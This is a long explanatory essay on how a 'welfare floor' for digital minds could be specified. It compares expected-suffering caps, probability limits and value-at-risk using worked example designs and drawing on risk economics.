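# Risk measures for a welfare floor: expected suffering, probability limits and tail averages

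## What a welfare floor is and what it has to measure

A welfare floor is a promise to limit how badly off newly created minds may become, which one party makes in return for another's consent to their creation. These minds would be conscious beings that a developer builds, copies and runs, most likely as software. Nobody yet knows whether software can be conscious, and a floor is a plan for the case in which it can.

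*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources, for several reasons, only one of which is population size. A growth-oriented party, which wants as many flourishing minds as possible, sees this as a reason to build them, while a suffering-focused party, which gives special priority to preventing suffering, sees the same capacity as a danger. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, lists the ability to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor for suffering on an astronomical scale. If the number of lives is fixed, some can still be long and horrible, but severe misery stays limited compared with a world in which the number can multiply.

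A welfare floor can limit expected suffering, the probability that minds fall below a set level of welfare, or the average suffering in the worst outcomes. A plan can meet one of these limits and fail another, so a large part of what the two parties have to negotiate is which limit to use.

### The bargain

An early statement of the deal appears in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011). Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70 per cent that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduces, not counting happiness. He had in mind simulated animals and people, learning algorithms inside larger systems that might feel something like pain, and sources of suffering that nobody has yet thought of. He still advised people who share his values not to fight expansion. He reasoned that others would probably go ahead anyway, and that resistance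 offered a tiny chance of complete victory, while accepting expansion in exchange for safeguards offered a better chance of getting an appreciable part of what they want.

Both sides can gain from a compromise when they care about different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning outright. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so a fight has an expected value of 50 for each side. If the welfarists instead remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care least about, each side might get about 60 for certain. Neither side has to respect the other's values. Similarly, when minds are engineered, a growth-oriented party may give up little by avoiding designs that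 carry a risk of torment, provided that the population can still grow. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also describes some kind of trade or compromise, together with partial moral agreement, as the most likely route to a very good future.

Tomasik also describes a similar case, in which a robotics company trains its machines with an algorithm that works extremely well but causes them conscious suffering. After a long dispute, the legislature lets the company keep using the algorithm only where it shows an ethics committee a clear need. This creates an approval procedure but doesn't specify how much suffering the committee may approve, and a welfare floor would set that limit.

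The bound has to be a number because no builder can truthfully promise that no mind will ever suffer. As long as each mind has some chance of a fault, however small, the only way to guarantee that is to create no minds. A builder can instead offer a figure for how likely, how widespread or how severe the suffering may be. Whether that figure is good enough depends partly on the no-agreement baseline, which is the distribution of suffering that each party expects if the talks fail.

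### Who would ask for a floor

Knutsson and Vinding, in a general introduction to suffering-focused ethics, describe a varied group of moral views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than discomforts. They draw no sharp line around the group. Most of its members hold that other things matter too, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), a statement by a research group that works on worst-case risks from AI. Four types matter for the bargain:

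- Strong negative utilitarianism: the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering, and happiness has no weight of its own.
- Weak negative utilitarianism: happiness counts, but suffering counts for more, at some rate of exchange.
- Lexical views: some suffering is worse than any amount of lesser harm, and no amount of benefit can outweigh it.
- Duty-based views: certain ways of treating individuals are wrong whatever the totals come to.

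Knutsson and Vinding cite Ohlsson's 1979 Principle of Unacceptable Tradeoffs as an example of a categorical norm of this last sort. The principle forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if that means someone else dies, suffers unbearably or is degraded, and it takes precedence over every other consideration.

*Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, by Ord, distinguishes a strict and a milder version of lexical views. On the strict version, no amount of happiness can make up for even a pinprick. On the milder version, this is true only of suffering beyond some amount, so a floor with a cut-off level fits it much better. Ord opposed all these views, and Knutsson (2016) replied that his essay is an inadequate introduction to them because it makes strong claims without enough caveats or references to published replies, but the definitions used here don't depend on those claims.

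### Threshold, fallen minds and total suffering

The threshold, written t, is the welfare level below which a mind counts as suffering unacceptably. A fallen mind is one whose welfare drops below t. Other figures mean little until the parties agree on t, and the sources give only rough guidance on where to set it. Knutsson and Vinding's example of severe suffering is that of someone whose entire family has just been murdered, which they say is far from the most gruesome case imaginable. They also give weight to the victim's own verdict, for instance that the state is unbearable or that no good could make up for it. That verdict could serve as a test for t, but not the only one, because some beings cannot form such judgements and others are too distressed to do so. Knutsson and Vinding regard severe suffering without consent as a serious moral problem in those cases too, which would include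 an engineered mind with no means of complaint.

Three quantities describe a single possible future. N is the number of all minds in it and K the number of fallen minds. S is total suffering, in units of one mind suffering at threshold depth for one lifetime. If sᵢ stands for the suffering of mind number i over its whole life, then

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N, with every sᵢ zero or greater.

No term in S is negative, so a happy mind leaves S unchanged. A party that thinks happiness can make up for suffering has to count happiness outside S.

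Nobody knows in advance which future will come about. A design is a way of building and running a population of minds, and it fixes a probability distribution over S and K: a list of what might happen and how likely each item is. Expected suffering, E[S], is the average of S over that list, with each future weighted by its probability:

E[S] = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + …

A design with a 99 per cent chance of no suffering and a 1 per cent chance of 500 units has an expected suffering of 0.01 × 500 = 5 units, although neither possible outcome is 5 units.

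### Two distributions that are easy to confuse

The word "distribution" can refer to the spread of welfare across minds within one future or to the spread of total suffering across possible futures, so "the worst one per cent" can mean two things. In a population of a billion, the worst-off one per cent of minds is a group of ten million, and every future has such a group, even one in which every mind is content. The worst one per cent of futures is a set of possible histories, and the history that actually occurs will probably not be among them. A cap on the average of the worst outcomes for S applies to this second kind of distribution, across possible futures.

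A small model from the ethics of risk separates the two. *Evaluating risky prospects* (Bovens, 2014) represents a risky policy as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each possible state of the world. Its examples come from food safety and have three people and three equally likely states. A healthy person has a utility of 1 and a dead person has a utility of 0.

| Prospect | Deaths in state 1 | Deaths in state 2 | Deaths in state 3 | Who dies |
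|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated risk | 3 | 0 | 0 | everyone or no one |
| Anti-correlated risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | a different person in each state |
| Focused risk | 1 | 1 | 1 | the same person in every state |

The average expected utility is two thirds in all three prospects, so a utilitarian who follows it is indifferent between them, but other people need not be. Someone who above all wants to avoid a catastrophe will rank correlated risk lowest, because only it includes a state in which everyone dies. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will rank it highest, because everyone fares alike in each of its states. Bovens does not choose between these rankings, but suggests that the fear of catastrophe may matter more when the bad outcome is death, and inequality more when it is a ruinous medical bill. Severe suffering looks more like death than like a medical bill, but that is a moral judgement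 that cannot be derived from the grid.

A floor based only on the rows, each individual's own prospects, can miss what happens in a column, a single scenario. *Assessing risky social situations* gives climate change as an example. If everyone might gain or lose depending on which scenario occurs, climate change need not lower anyone's expected utility beforehand. Under a rule that evaluates individual expectations, the change will then count as harmless beforehand but catastrophic once it has happened.

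Safety engineers assess individual and societal risk separately for this reason. In TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards*, individual risk serves equity between people, while the societal perspective covers total effect and large-scale accidents.

### Choices inside the formula

Any formula for a floor also settles several questions that its wording may never mention.

One question is whether the unit is a whole life or a moment. Center on Long-Term Risk poses a choice between a painless death now and a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss. As a whole, the second life might score far above the threshold. But Center on Long-Term Risk also considers the person as a series of "person moments", and many of the moments in that week would refuse the deal. Adding up suffering over time only partly fixes this. A week is roughly one two-thousandth of forty years,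 so a week at a thousand times threshold depth adds only about half a unit to S, less than a mind that spends its entire life barely past the line. A floor for whole lives also needs a rule for where one software life stops and the next begins, because the developer can decide this.

A welfare floor must also specify whether it limits a total or a rate. Tomasik expects more computation to mean more suffering unless the "suffering density" of the computation is exceedingly low. A cap on density, such as one fallen mind in every ten thousand, permits a hundred fallen minds in a population of a million and a hundred thousand in a population of a billion, whereas a cap on the total stays the same as the population grows. Industrial safety uses both kinds of figure. NTNU's *risk metrics* defines individual risk per annum as one person's yearly probability of being killed, and potential loss of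 life as the expected number of deaths per year, which for a workplace of n people equals n times the individual risk. A party that wants growth will prefer a cap on the rate, while a party worried about the total amount of misery has good reason to resist it.

The formula must also either measure how intense the suffering is, as S does, or count only the minds below the threshold, as K does. Suppose that S includes even slight discomforts, and that each of a billion contented minds suffers one thousandth of a unit. The sum is a million units, the same as for a thousand minds at a depth of 1,000 units each. Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that many people would accept such sums, because minor suffering inside happy lives does not seem to add up to something bad overall, whereas moments of torture-level suffering do seem to make a world worse. K leaves out the discomforts, but it counts a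 mind just below the threshold the same as one a thousand times further below it.

### Three designs

Three imaginary designs, each with N = 1 billion, show how the formulas differ. The figures are round numbers for easy arithmetic, and nobody has measured anything like them in a real population. Minds that do not fall contribute nothing to S. Every fallen mind suffers for its whole life, so the question of lives and moments does not arise.

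| Design | What can go wrong | Possible values of K | Suffering of each fallen mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each mind independently has a one-in-a-million chance of falling | any whole number from 0 to 1 billion | 1 unit |
| B | With probability one in a million, a common fault makes all minds fall | 0 or 1 billion | 1 unit |
| C | The same common fault, with the same probability | 0 or 1 billion | 1,000 units |

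If the fault occurs, S is a billion units in design B and a trillion in design C. Otherwise it is zero in both.

Common faults are a familiar subject in nuclear safety, where the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. The American regulator, the NRC, counts failures as common cause only if, among other conditions, a single shared cause reaches several components within a limited period through a "coupling mechanism". Failures among copies of one program would seem to meet these conditions easily. An error in training could be the cause and copying the coupling mechanism, or a faulty update could reach every running mind on the same day. A real population would probably lie between A and B, with some faults limited to single minds and others common to whole product lines.

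Every mind has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in all three designs. In A this is true by construction. In B and C a mind falls if and only if the common fault occurs, and that fault has the same probability. A mind that knew only its own prospects could not tell A from B, since falls are equally deep in both. B is Bovens's correlated risk on a large scale, and A has independent risks, which his anti-correlated case stands in for. None of the three designs contains his focused risk, in which certain individuals bear nearly all of the danger, but a real population might if one model line were less stable than the rest.

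Design C goes beyond his examples, in which the worst outcome has a single fixed depth. Its shared fault is a rare extreme state, meaning a possible future or a condition of a mind with very low probability and very great suffering. In 999,999 cases out of a million, the owner of design C will see a billion minds live out their lives without any of them falling below the floor.

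## A limit on expected suffering

The simplest promise that a builder can make is a cap on the average. The parties agree on a number b, in the same units as S, and the builder may run only designs that satisfy

E[S] ≤ b.

For the three imaginary designs the calculation takes a line each:

- Design A: 1 billion minds × a one-in-a-million chance × 1 unit = 1,000 units.
- Design B: a one-in-a-million chance × 1 billion units = 1,000 units.
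- Design C: a one-in-a-million chance × 1 trillion units = 1 million units.

With b set at 1,000, A and B pass and C fails. With b at a million, all three pass.

A and B tie although A almost always produces about a thousand fallen minds (between 900 and 1,100 in 998 cases out of a thousand) and B almost always produces none. The tie follows from a basic property of averages, which is that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, whether or not the terms move together:

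E[S] = E[s₁] + E[s₂] + … + E[s_N].

Expected suffering is 1,000 units in both designs, because each of the billion minds contributes a millionth of a unit. Correlation between the minds doesn't change this total, so a limit on expected suffering allows both designs or neither, even though Bovens's catastrophe-averse person would rank B below A.

Expected suffering weights a rare extreme state by its probability. If the builder of C cut the probability of the common fault from one in a million to one in a billion, expected suffering would drop to 1,000 units and C would tie with A and B. But the fault, if it occurred, would still torment a billion minds at a thousand times the threshold depth.

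A cap on the average still limits disasters. Because S is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of S reaching any level x is at most b/x. With b at 1,000, a future with a billion units of suffering can have a probability of at most one in a million, which is exactly its probability under design B. A future with a trillion units can have a probability of at most one in a billion. A party that rejects the rule must explain why a disaster a thousand times larger should be more than a thousand times rarer.

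The sum property also makes the rule easy to administer. If ten developers each keep expected suffering under 100 units, their total stays under 1,000, even if their faults are linked. A regulator could therefore divide a single budget among them.

### How many times worse

Design C's expected suffering, E[S], depends on the claim that each mind that falls below the floor is a thousand times worse off than a mind at threshold depth. E[S] has no meaning without claims of this kind, and they require more than a ranking of states.

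Suppose the parties agree only that torment is worse than severe pain. One design puts a single mind in severe pain for certain, and a second carries a 1 per cent chance of putting a single mind in torment. If severe pain scores 2 and torment scores 3, the first design has an expected score of 2 and the second 0.03, so the first is worse. If torment scores 1,000 instead, which is also consistent with the parties' ranking, the second design's expected score is 10 and it becomes the worse one.

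The rule therefore needs a cardinal scale, on which one state is a definite number of times worse than another. One way to build such a scale is to ask people how many lifetimes at threshold depth they would accept to prevent one lifetime of torment. If someone would accept up to 1,000, torment is worth 1,000 units on their scale. If they would accept any number, torment has no finite value on the scale, and the rule cannot represent their view.

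Measuring intensity would not settle the matter either, because badness may rise faster than intensity. Suppose a state of intensity x has badness x^γ, where γ (gamma) is a number the parties choose. The fallen minds in A and B have intensity 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so those designs stay at 1,000 units. Design C moves a long way:

| γ | Badness of each fallen mind in C | E[S] for C | Fault probability at which C meets a cap of 1,000 |
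|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | one in a billion |
| 1.5 | about 31,600 | about 32 million | about one in 32 billion |
| 2 | 1 million | 1 billion | one in a trillion |

The curve also gives less weight to mild suffering. In the earlier example, the slight discomforts of a billion contented minds added up to a million units, but with γ = 2 they add up to only 1,000. A party that doubts such sums can therefore build much of that doubt into the rule by insisting on a steep curve. Measuring a mind can't determine the right γ, and a builder who gets γ = 1 into the contract instead of γ = 2 gains a factor of a thousand on design C.

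This curve applies to each mind's suffering. Squaring the total S is a different step, and it would break the tie because the average of S² is about a million for A and a trillion for B. Squaring the total reflects an attitude to risk, which is separate from any view about how bad intense pain is for the one who feels it.

### A total or a rate per mind

The choice between capping a total and capping a rate applies here too: the parties can write E[S] ≤ b or E[S]/N ≤ r. The table shows how far the two come apart as design A grows, with a rate cap of one millionth of a unit per mind and a total cap of 1,000 units:

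| Minds | E[S] permitted by the rate cap | Risk per mind needed to meet the total cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | one in a million |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | one in a billion |
| 1 quadrillion | 1 billion | one in a trillion |

With a quadrillion minds, the rate cap permits as much suffering in the ordinary course of things as the full catastrophe in design B would cause. A defender of the rate cap can answer that no mind's prospects are any worse, since each still faces a one-in-a-million risk. That is a fair answer to a mind concerned with its own chances, but not to a party concerned with the number of victims. Such a party will want safety to improve at least as fast as the population grows, as a cap on the total requires.

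A rate cap should also specify how to calculate the rate when the population size is uncertain. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of a million minds, none of them suffering, and a 1 per cent chance of a trillion minds, of whom one in ten thousand falls to threshold depth. Expected suffering is a million units. A contract could define the rate as the probability-weighted average of the rates in each future, which is one in a million. Or it could define it as expected suffering divided by the expected number of minds, which is about one in ten thousand. The second figure is about a hundred times larger because averaging the rates gives a huge population no more weight than a small one of equal probability.

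### Which futures supply the suffering

A single average can hide where the suffering comes from. Baumann takes up this question in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, an essay for people who want to reduce future suffering and have to decide how much effort the worst scenarios deserve. He ranks all futures by how much suffering they contain, takes the worst share q, and adds up probability times suffering over that share alone:

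E_q = ∫ S dP, taken over the worst share q of futures.

This partial expectation is the amount that the worst futures contribute to E[S]. (Dividing it by q would give their average, which is CVaR.) Baumann then proposes tests for whether extremes dominate. One is that more than half of expected suffering comes from the worst 1 per cent of futures, and another is that more than 80 per cent comes from the worst 5 per cent. He calls these cut-offs arbitrary. He also borrows the Gini coefficient from the study of income inequality,

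G = (2/E[S]) ∫₀¹ E_q dq − 1,

which is 0 if every future contains the same suffering and approaches 1 if a sliver of futures contains all of it. On this measure extremes dominate if G is at least, say, 0.75.

The lognormal and Pareto families of distributions matter most here. A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together. Baumann gives its Gini coefficient as erf(σ/2), where erf is the error function and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A Pareto distribution has a tail that shrinks as a power of size, at a rate set by its index a, and its Gini coefficient is 1/(2a − 1). Standard formulas give the share due to the worst 1 per cent.

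| Distribution of S | Gini coefficient | Share of E[S] from the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.02 | 1.1% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.52 | 9% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 0.83 | 66% |
| Designs B and C | 0.999999 | 100% |

The tests can give different results. A lognormal distribution with σ = 2 passes the test on the Gini coefficient but fails the one on the worst 1 per cent. A lognormal distribution passes both only if σ exceeds about 2.33, which means that an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of suffering multiplies the amount of suffering by more than ten.

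Baumann recommends spending a significant fraction of resources on worst cases and the rest on other outcomes. War casualties seem to follow a Pareto distribution and natural disasters are also heavy-tailed, yet people don't generally devote everything to the worst cases, so he thinks common sense only moderately supports a focus on extremes. He considers two reasons why future suffering might be different. Most futures may contain almost none of the suffering that is physically possible, which leaves room for outcomes many orders of magnitude worse, and threats between powerful agents could lead to them. He finds neither reason strong, since wars also span many orders of magnitude and large-scale threats seem very unlikely to materialise. He favours a lognormal model but leaves the size of σ open.

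Baumann's moderate conclusion applies only partly to a welfare floor. It concerns broad states of the world, such as how much the main actors cooperate, with each state scored by its expected suffering. Averaging within each state smooths out the extremes. A design fixes a distribution over final totals of suffering, where he thinks extremes are more likely to dominate. E[S] is the same either way, but a party that studies only broad states may miss the shared fault that accounts for nearly all of it.

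### When the average is infinite

Some distributions have no finite average. For a Pareto distribution with smallest value m and index a, the probability that S exceeds x is (m/x)^a, and for a above 1 the mean is

E[S] = a·m / (a − 1).

The mean is 3m for an index of 1.5, 11m for 1.1 and 101m for 1.01. At an index of 1 it is infinite. Each doubling in the size of the disaster then halves its probability, so every band from x to 2x adds the same amount to the mean, about 0.69m, and there are infinitely many bands. Below 1, later bands add more than earlier ones, so the mean is also infinite. In both cases, the design cannot meet any finite limit b. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that suffering follows such a distribution makes E[S] infinite for the whole design.

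One can cap the outcomes, but the mean then depends on the cap. With an index of one half and m = 1, counting every outcome above a trillion units as exactly a trillion gives a mean of about 2 million. Raising the cap to a hundred trillion gives about 20 million.

The best-known argument that such averages occur in practice comes from climate economics. Weitzman (2009) proved the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. In his model, people know the average growth of consumption over the next two centuries or so, but must estimate its spread from a finite number of observations. If they knew the spread, growth could follow a bell curve with negligible extremes. Once they average over the spread's possible values, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a tail that shrinks only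 as a power of the distance from the center. More data help, but never enough, because disasters are rare and there are few data points on them.

In Weitzman's theorem, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption to people left with almost nothing rises exponentially. The rise in value eventually outweighs the fall in probability, so the amount of present consumption worth giving up for one sure extra unit in the future grows without limit. Weitzman keeps this amount finite by setting a minimum level of consumption below which society would not survive, but the result then depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows.

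His mechanism applies to Baumann's lognormal model. If σ is known, expected suffering is finite, however large σ is. But suppose the parties must learn σ from finite data, starting from a prior that has no upper bound and a tail that declines only as a power of σ. Then the logarithm of suffering follows a Student-t distribution, and expected suffering is infinite.

Nordhaus disputed how widely the theorem applies. His reply was published as *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), and a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives the fuller argument. He used a Pareto example to show that a fat tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. Expected utility stays finite when risk aversion and the fatness of the tail are moderate, and becomes infinite when both are greater. He also examined historical collapses in consumption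 and found that their tail did not appear fat enough for the theorem to apply.

A limit on expected suffering can give more weight to deeper suffering by raising depth to a power γ. If the depth of a mind's suffering follows a Pareto distribution with index a, the weighted depth follows one with index a/γ, and its average is finite only if that index is above 1. When a is 1.5, the average is finite if γ is 1, but if γ is 2 the index falls to 0.75 and the average is infinite. A suffering-focused party might insist on a high γ, which can make its own cap impossible to meet.

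Nordhaus also offers a practical check, which is to repeat a calculation while including rarer and rarer events. In his example, a planner decides how far from a fault line people must build, first considering only earthquakes with a yearly probability of at least 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, then 0.01 per cent. If the safe distance stops changing, the calculation works, though the tail may still matter a great deal. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best policy, and he calls this strong tail dominance. Design C shows weak tail dominance, because its expected suffering is zero when everything rarer than one in 100,000 is left out, rises to a million units once the common fault is included, and stays there.

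Later tests give mixed results even in climate economics, where the models are far better developed than any model of suffering in software. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each and estimated the tail index of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by one more tonne of emissions. Two models had thin tails, in PAGE's case partly because its inputs have fixed upper and lower limits. The third, FUND, had an index below 1 at low discount rates and a thinner tail at higher ones, because the greatest uncertainties lie furthest in the future. For a party that does not discount suffering merely for being in the future, the runs with low discount rates are the closest analogy.

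The one legitimate way Weitzman allows to avoid an infinite expected loss is strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage. Builders of digital minds have an advantage over climate planners here, because a contract can limit how many minds run and for how long. Only the depth of suffering would then have no limit. If it also has a ceiling, E[S] must be finite, although it may still depend heavily on that ceiling, which nobody has measured.

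### When the average is undefined

Since S is never negative, its expectation is always either a finite number or infinity. A growth-oriented party that subtracts suffering from happiness can face a worse problem, a gamble with no expected value. Wilkinson (2026) illustrates this in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* with the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with alternating signs. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose terms can be reordered to give any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any gamble that includes some chance of playing it.

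Wilkinson argues that the total value of the real future may have no defined expectation. He imagines civilisation spreading into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster may found new ones or die out, and life in it may be good or bad on average. If clusters reproduce at least as fast as they die, the distribution of total value has tails so fat that its expectation is undefined. Anyone who gives this model some probability and relies on expected value alone can never rank one option above another, or even rank an option as equal to itself.

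He considers two ways out. The first is to be sensitive to risk, so that extreme outcomes count for less than their full size. For suffering, this means each additional unit matters less than the one before, which few suffering-focused parties would accept. He prefers the second, which compares two options level by level, matching the worst outcomes of one with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on. This method adds up the differences, leaving out a small slice at each end, and then takes the limit as the slices shrink to nothing.

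This method can rank designs for a welfare floor even when their expected suffering is infinite. It ranks a design above the no-agreement baseline if the design has less suffering at every level. But the design's expected suffering can still be infinite and therefore above b, so the parties would have to promise an improvement on the baseline instead of an absolute cap.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

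Even a finite average can lead to conclusions that most people find hard to accept. Suppose the cap is 1,000 units and somebody describes a state with 10³⁰ units of suffering. At a probability of 10⁻²⁰, that state adds ten billion units to the average, which is ten million times the cap. To meet the cap, the builder would have to show that the probability is below 10⁻²⁷, and no test could show that. Anyone could then block any design by describing a large enough disaster. Nordhaus makes the same complaint about the utility functions in Weitzman's model, under which a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact. Wilkinson finds that his own preferred theory has a similar implication. If the future has the fat tails he describes and is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the chance of a good long-term future, however slight, outweighs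 any finite benefit today.

The obvious repair is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but this misses risks that are negligible individually and add up. If the cut-off is one in a million and ten thousand developers each run a design with an independent one-in-ten-million chance of disaster, each developer may ignore the risk, but the chance of at least one disaster is about one in a thousand. Nordhaus suggests treating the worst outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. That deals with the asteroid example but does little about 10³⁰ units, which is already finite.

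A better reply is that the parties can cap the increase in expected suffering over the no-agreement baseline. A terrible future that is equally likely with and without the bargain adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. Nordhaus makes a similar point about asteroids: if no policy can prevent the very worst strikes, they should not affect the choice of policy, however much they dominate the expected loss. An objector then has to explain why this particular design makes the terrible future more likely. Many imagined disasters would drop out, because one can just as easily imagine that the design prevents them. Baumann adds that anyone who wagers on one specific catastrophe overlooks those nobody has thought of, so even someone who believes that extremes dominate may prefer measures that help across many scenarios.

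This reply is weakest where the bargain creates the means of suffering on a vast scale. Running a quadrillion minds plausibly raises the probability that a quadrillion minds will be tormented, and that term does not cancel. A risk-neutral party should accept that any real increase in this probability adds to expected suffering and counts against the design. The parties can still reduce the expected suffering by limiting how many minds one fault can affect and how long those minds can run before somebody checks on them.

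## A limit on the probability of falling below the threshold

A builder can also promise to keep the probability of a specified bad event at or below ε, a rule called a chance constraint. The parties define the event and choose ε. The constraint depends only on whether the event occurs, so a future that barely qualifies counts the same as the worst possible one.

### From heating oil to climate targets

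Chance constraints come from industrial planning. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, published by Charnes, Cooper and Symonds in 1958, deals with scheduling heating oil production when weather and demand are uncertain. A planner cannot afford enough stock for every possible winter, but can require that supplies suffice with, say, 99 per cent probability and then look for the cheapest schedule that meets this requirement. A year later, Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* offered a general method for planning over time under uncertainty.

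Roy proposed a similar rule for investors in 1952. Under his "safety-first" principle, as Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) describe it in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, an investor minimises the probability of falling below a fixed disaster level, subject to a budget and a condition on expected wealth. A chance constraint only caps that probability, which leaves the planner free to pursue another goal. This suits a bargain with a growth-oriented party better, because without side conditions Roy's rule would favour creating no minds at all, which reduces the probability of a mind falling below the threshold to zero.

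As with a welfare floor, nobody can guarantee that a climate target will be met. Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty*, point out that keeping warming below 2°C in every possible outcome is impossible or at least very costly. They conclude that the 2°C target makes sense only as a limit on the probability of exceeding 2°C.

### Three ways to write the limit

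For a population of minds, the parties can choose between three bad events:

- A per-mind limit: P(wᵢ < t) ≤ ε for every mind i, where wᵢ is the welfare of mind i. Each mind, taken singly, has at most probability ε of falling.
- An any-mind limit: P(K ≥ 1) ≤ ε. The probability that at least one mind falls, anywhere in the population, is at most ε.
- A VaR limit: P(S > s) ≤ ε, where s is a level of total suffering that the parties choose.

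The VaR limit takes its name from value-at-risk, a measure that banks and their regulators use. The VaR of S at confidence level β is the lowest level of suffering that S stays at or below with probability at least β:

VaR_β(S) = min{x : P(S ≤ x) ≥ β}.

If S exceeds s with probability at most ε, then S stays at or below s with probability at least 1 − ε, so VaR at that confidence level can't be higher than s. The reasoning also works in reverse. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, therefore treat the two statements as the same constraint:

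P(S > s) ≤ ε if and only if VaR₁₋ε(S) ≤ s.

The any-mind limit has this form too, with K in place of S and zero in place of s. Parties who find zero too strict can allow a small number k of minds to fall below the floor and write P(K > k) ≤ ε.

Engineers face a similar choice when a system has to meet several requirements. They can set a separate probability for meeting each requirement, as the per-mind limit does for each mind, or a single probability for meeting all of them, as the any-mind limit does. Sarykalin and colleagues note that modellers have little guidance on which probabilities to set.

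A per-mind limit also needs a rule for minds that may never exist. Suppose there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the builder will create a certain mind, which would then have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of falling below the threshold. The probability that it both exists and falls is one in a million, a hundred times lower than its risk once it exists. The limit protects the mind only if it applies to the risk given that the mind exists. The limit must also specify a period, because a yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about one in a thousand for a mind that runs for a thousand years.

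### The arithmetic of many minds

If N minds each have an independent probability p of falling, all of them stay above the threshold with probability (1 − p)^N, so

P(K ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million, the probability of at least one fall grows quickly:

| Number of minds | Probability that at least one falls |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |
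| 1 billion | all but certain |

In the last row, the chance that nobody falls is about one in 10⁴³⁴.

Solving the formula for p gives the largest risk each mind may carry, p = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/N). For small ε this is almost exactly ε/N. If ε is one in a million, each mind's risk can be at most about 10⁻¹⁵ with a billion minds, and at most about 10⁻²¹ with a quadrillion.

These figures assume independence, which copies of one program are unlikely to have. The union bound does without that assumption:

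P(K ≥ 1) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N.

It holds because adding up the separate risks counts a future with five fallen minds five times, so the sum can overstate the probability but never understate it. A builder who gets every mind's risk down to 10⁻¹⁵ therefore meets the limit for a billion minds, however their faults are linked. The bound also lets a regulator divide an any-mind limit among developers. If each of ten developers keeps the probability of a fall in its own population below one in ten million, the probability of a fall anywhere is below one in a million. (VaR limits do not divide this way, because the VaR of a sum can be greater than the sum of the VaRs.)

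The sum of the separate risks is also the expected number of fallen minds, E[K]. When falls are rare and independent, the union bound is nearly exact, so the any-mind limit of one in a million restricts E[K] to about a millionth. When all the minds fall together or not at all, the probability of any fall is just p, far below the union bound, and a billion minds can meet the same limit with an E[K] of 1,000. Measured by E[K], the limit is therefore a billion times stricter for independent faults than for a shared one.

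In Bovens's food-safety grid, the probability of any death is one third if all three people die in the same state, and 1 if a different person dies in each. If the three people had independent one-in-three risks, it would be 19/27, about 70 per cent. An any-mind limit of one third allows only the case in which everyone dies together. A per-mind limit of one third allows all three of these cases but rules out the focused risk, in which the same person dies in every state.

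### How the three designs fare

The minds in design A fall independently, while those in B and C all fall together, a thousand times deeper in C. With ε at one in a million, and with s at 1,000 units for the VaR limit, the results are:

| Limit | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-mind | passes | passes | passes |
| Any-mind | fails | passes | passes |
| VaR | fails | passes | passes |

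The per-mind limit treats all three designs alike because each mind's own risk is the same in all of them. The any-mind limit rejects A, where some mind is almost certain to fall below the threshold, and accepts B and C, where the probability that any mind falls is exactly one in a million. The VaR limit also accepts B and C but rejects A, where total suffering exceeds 1,000 units about half the time. Design C passes every probability limit in the table, even though its expected suffering is a thousand times a cap of 1,000 units.

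The VaR results depend heavily on the chosen numbers:

| Design | VaR when ε is one in a million | VaR when ε is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 1,150 units | about 1,170 units |
| B | 0 | 1 billion units |
| C | 0 | 1 trillion units |

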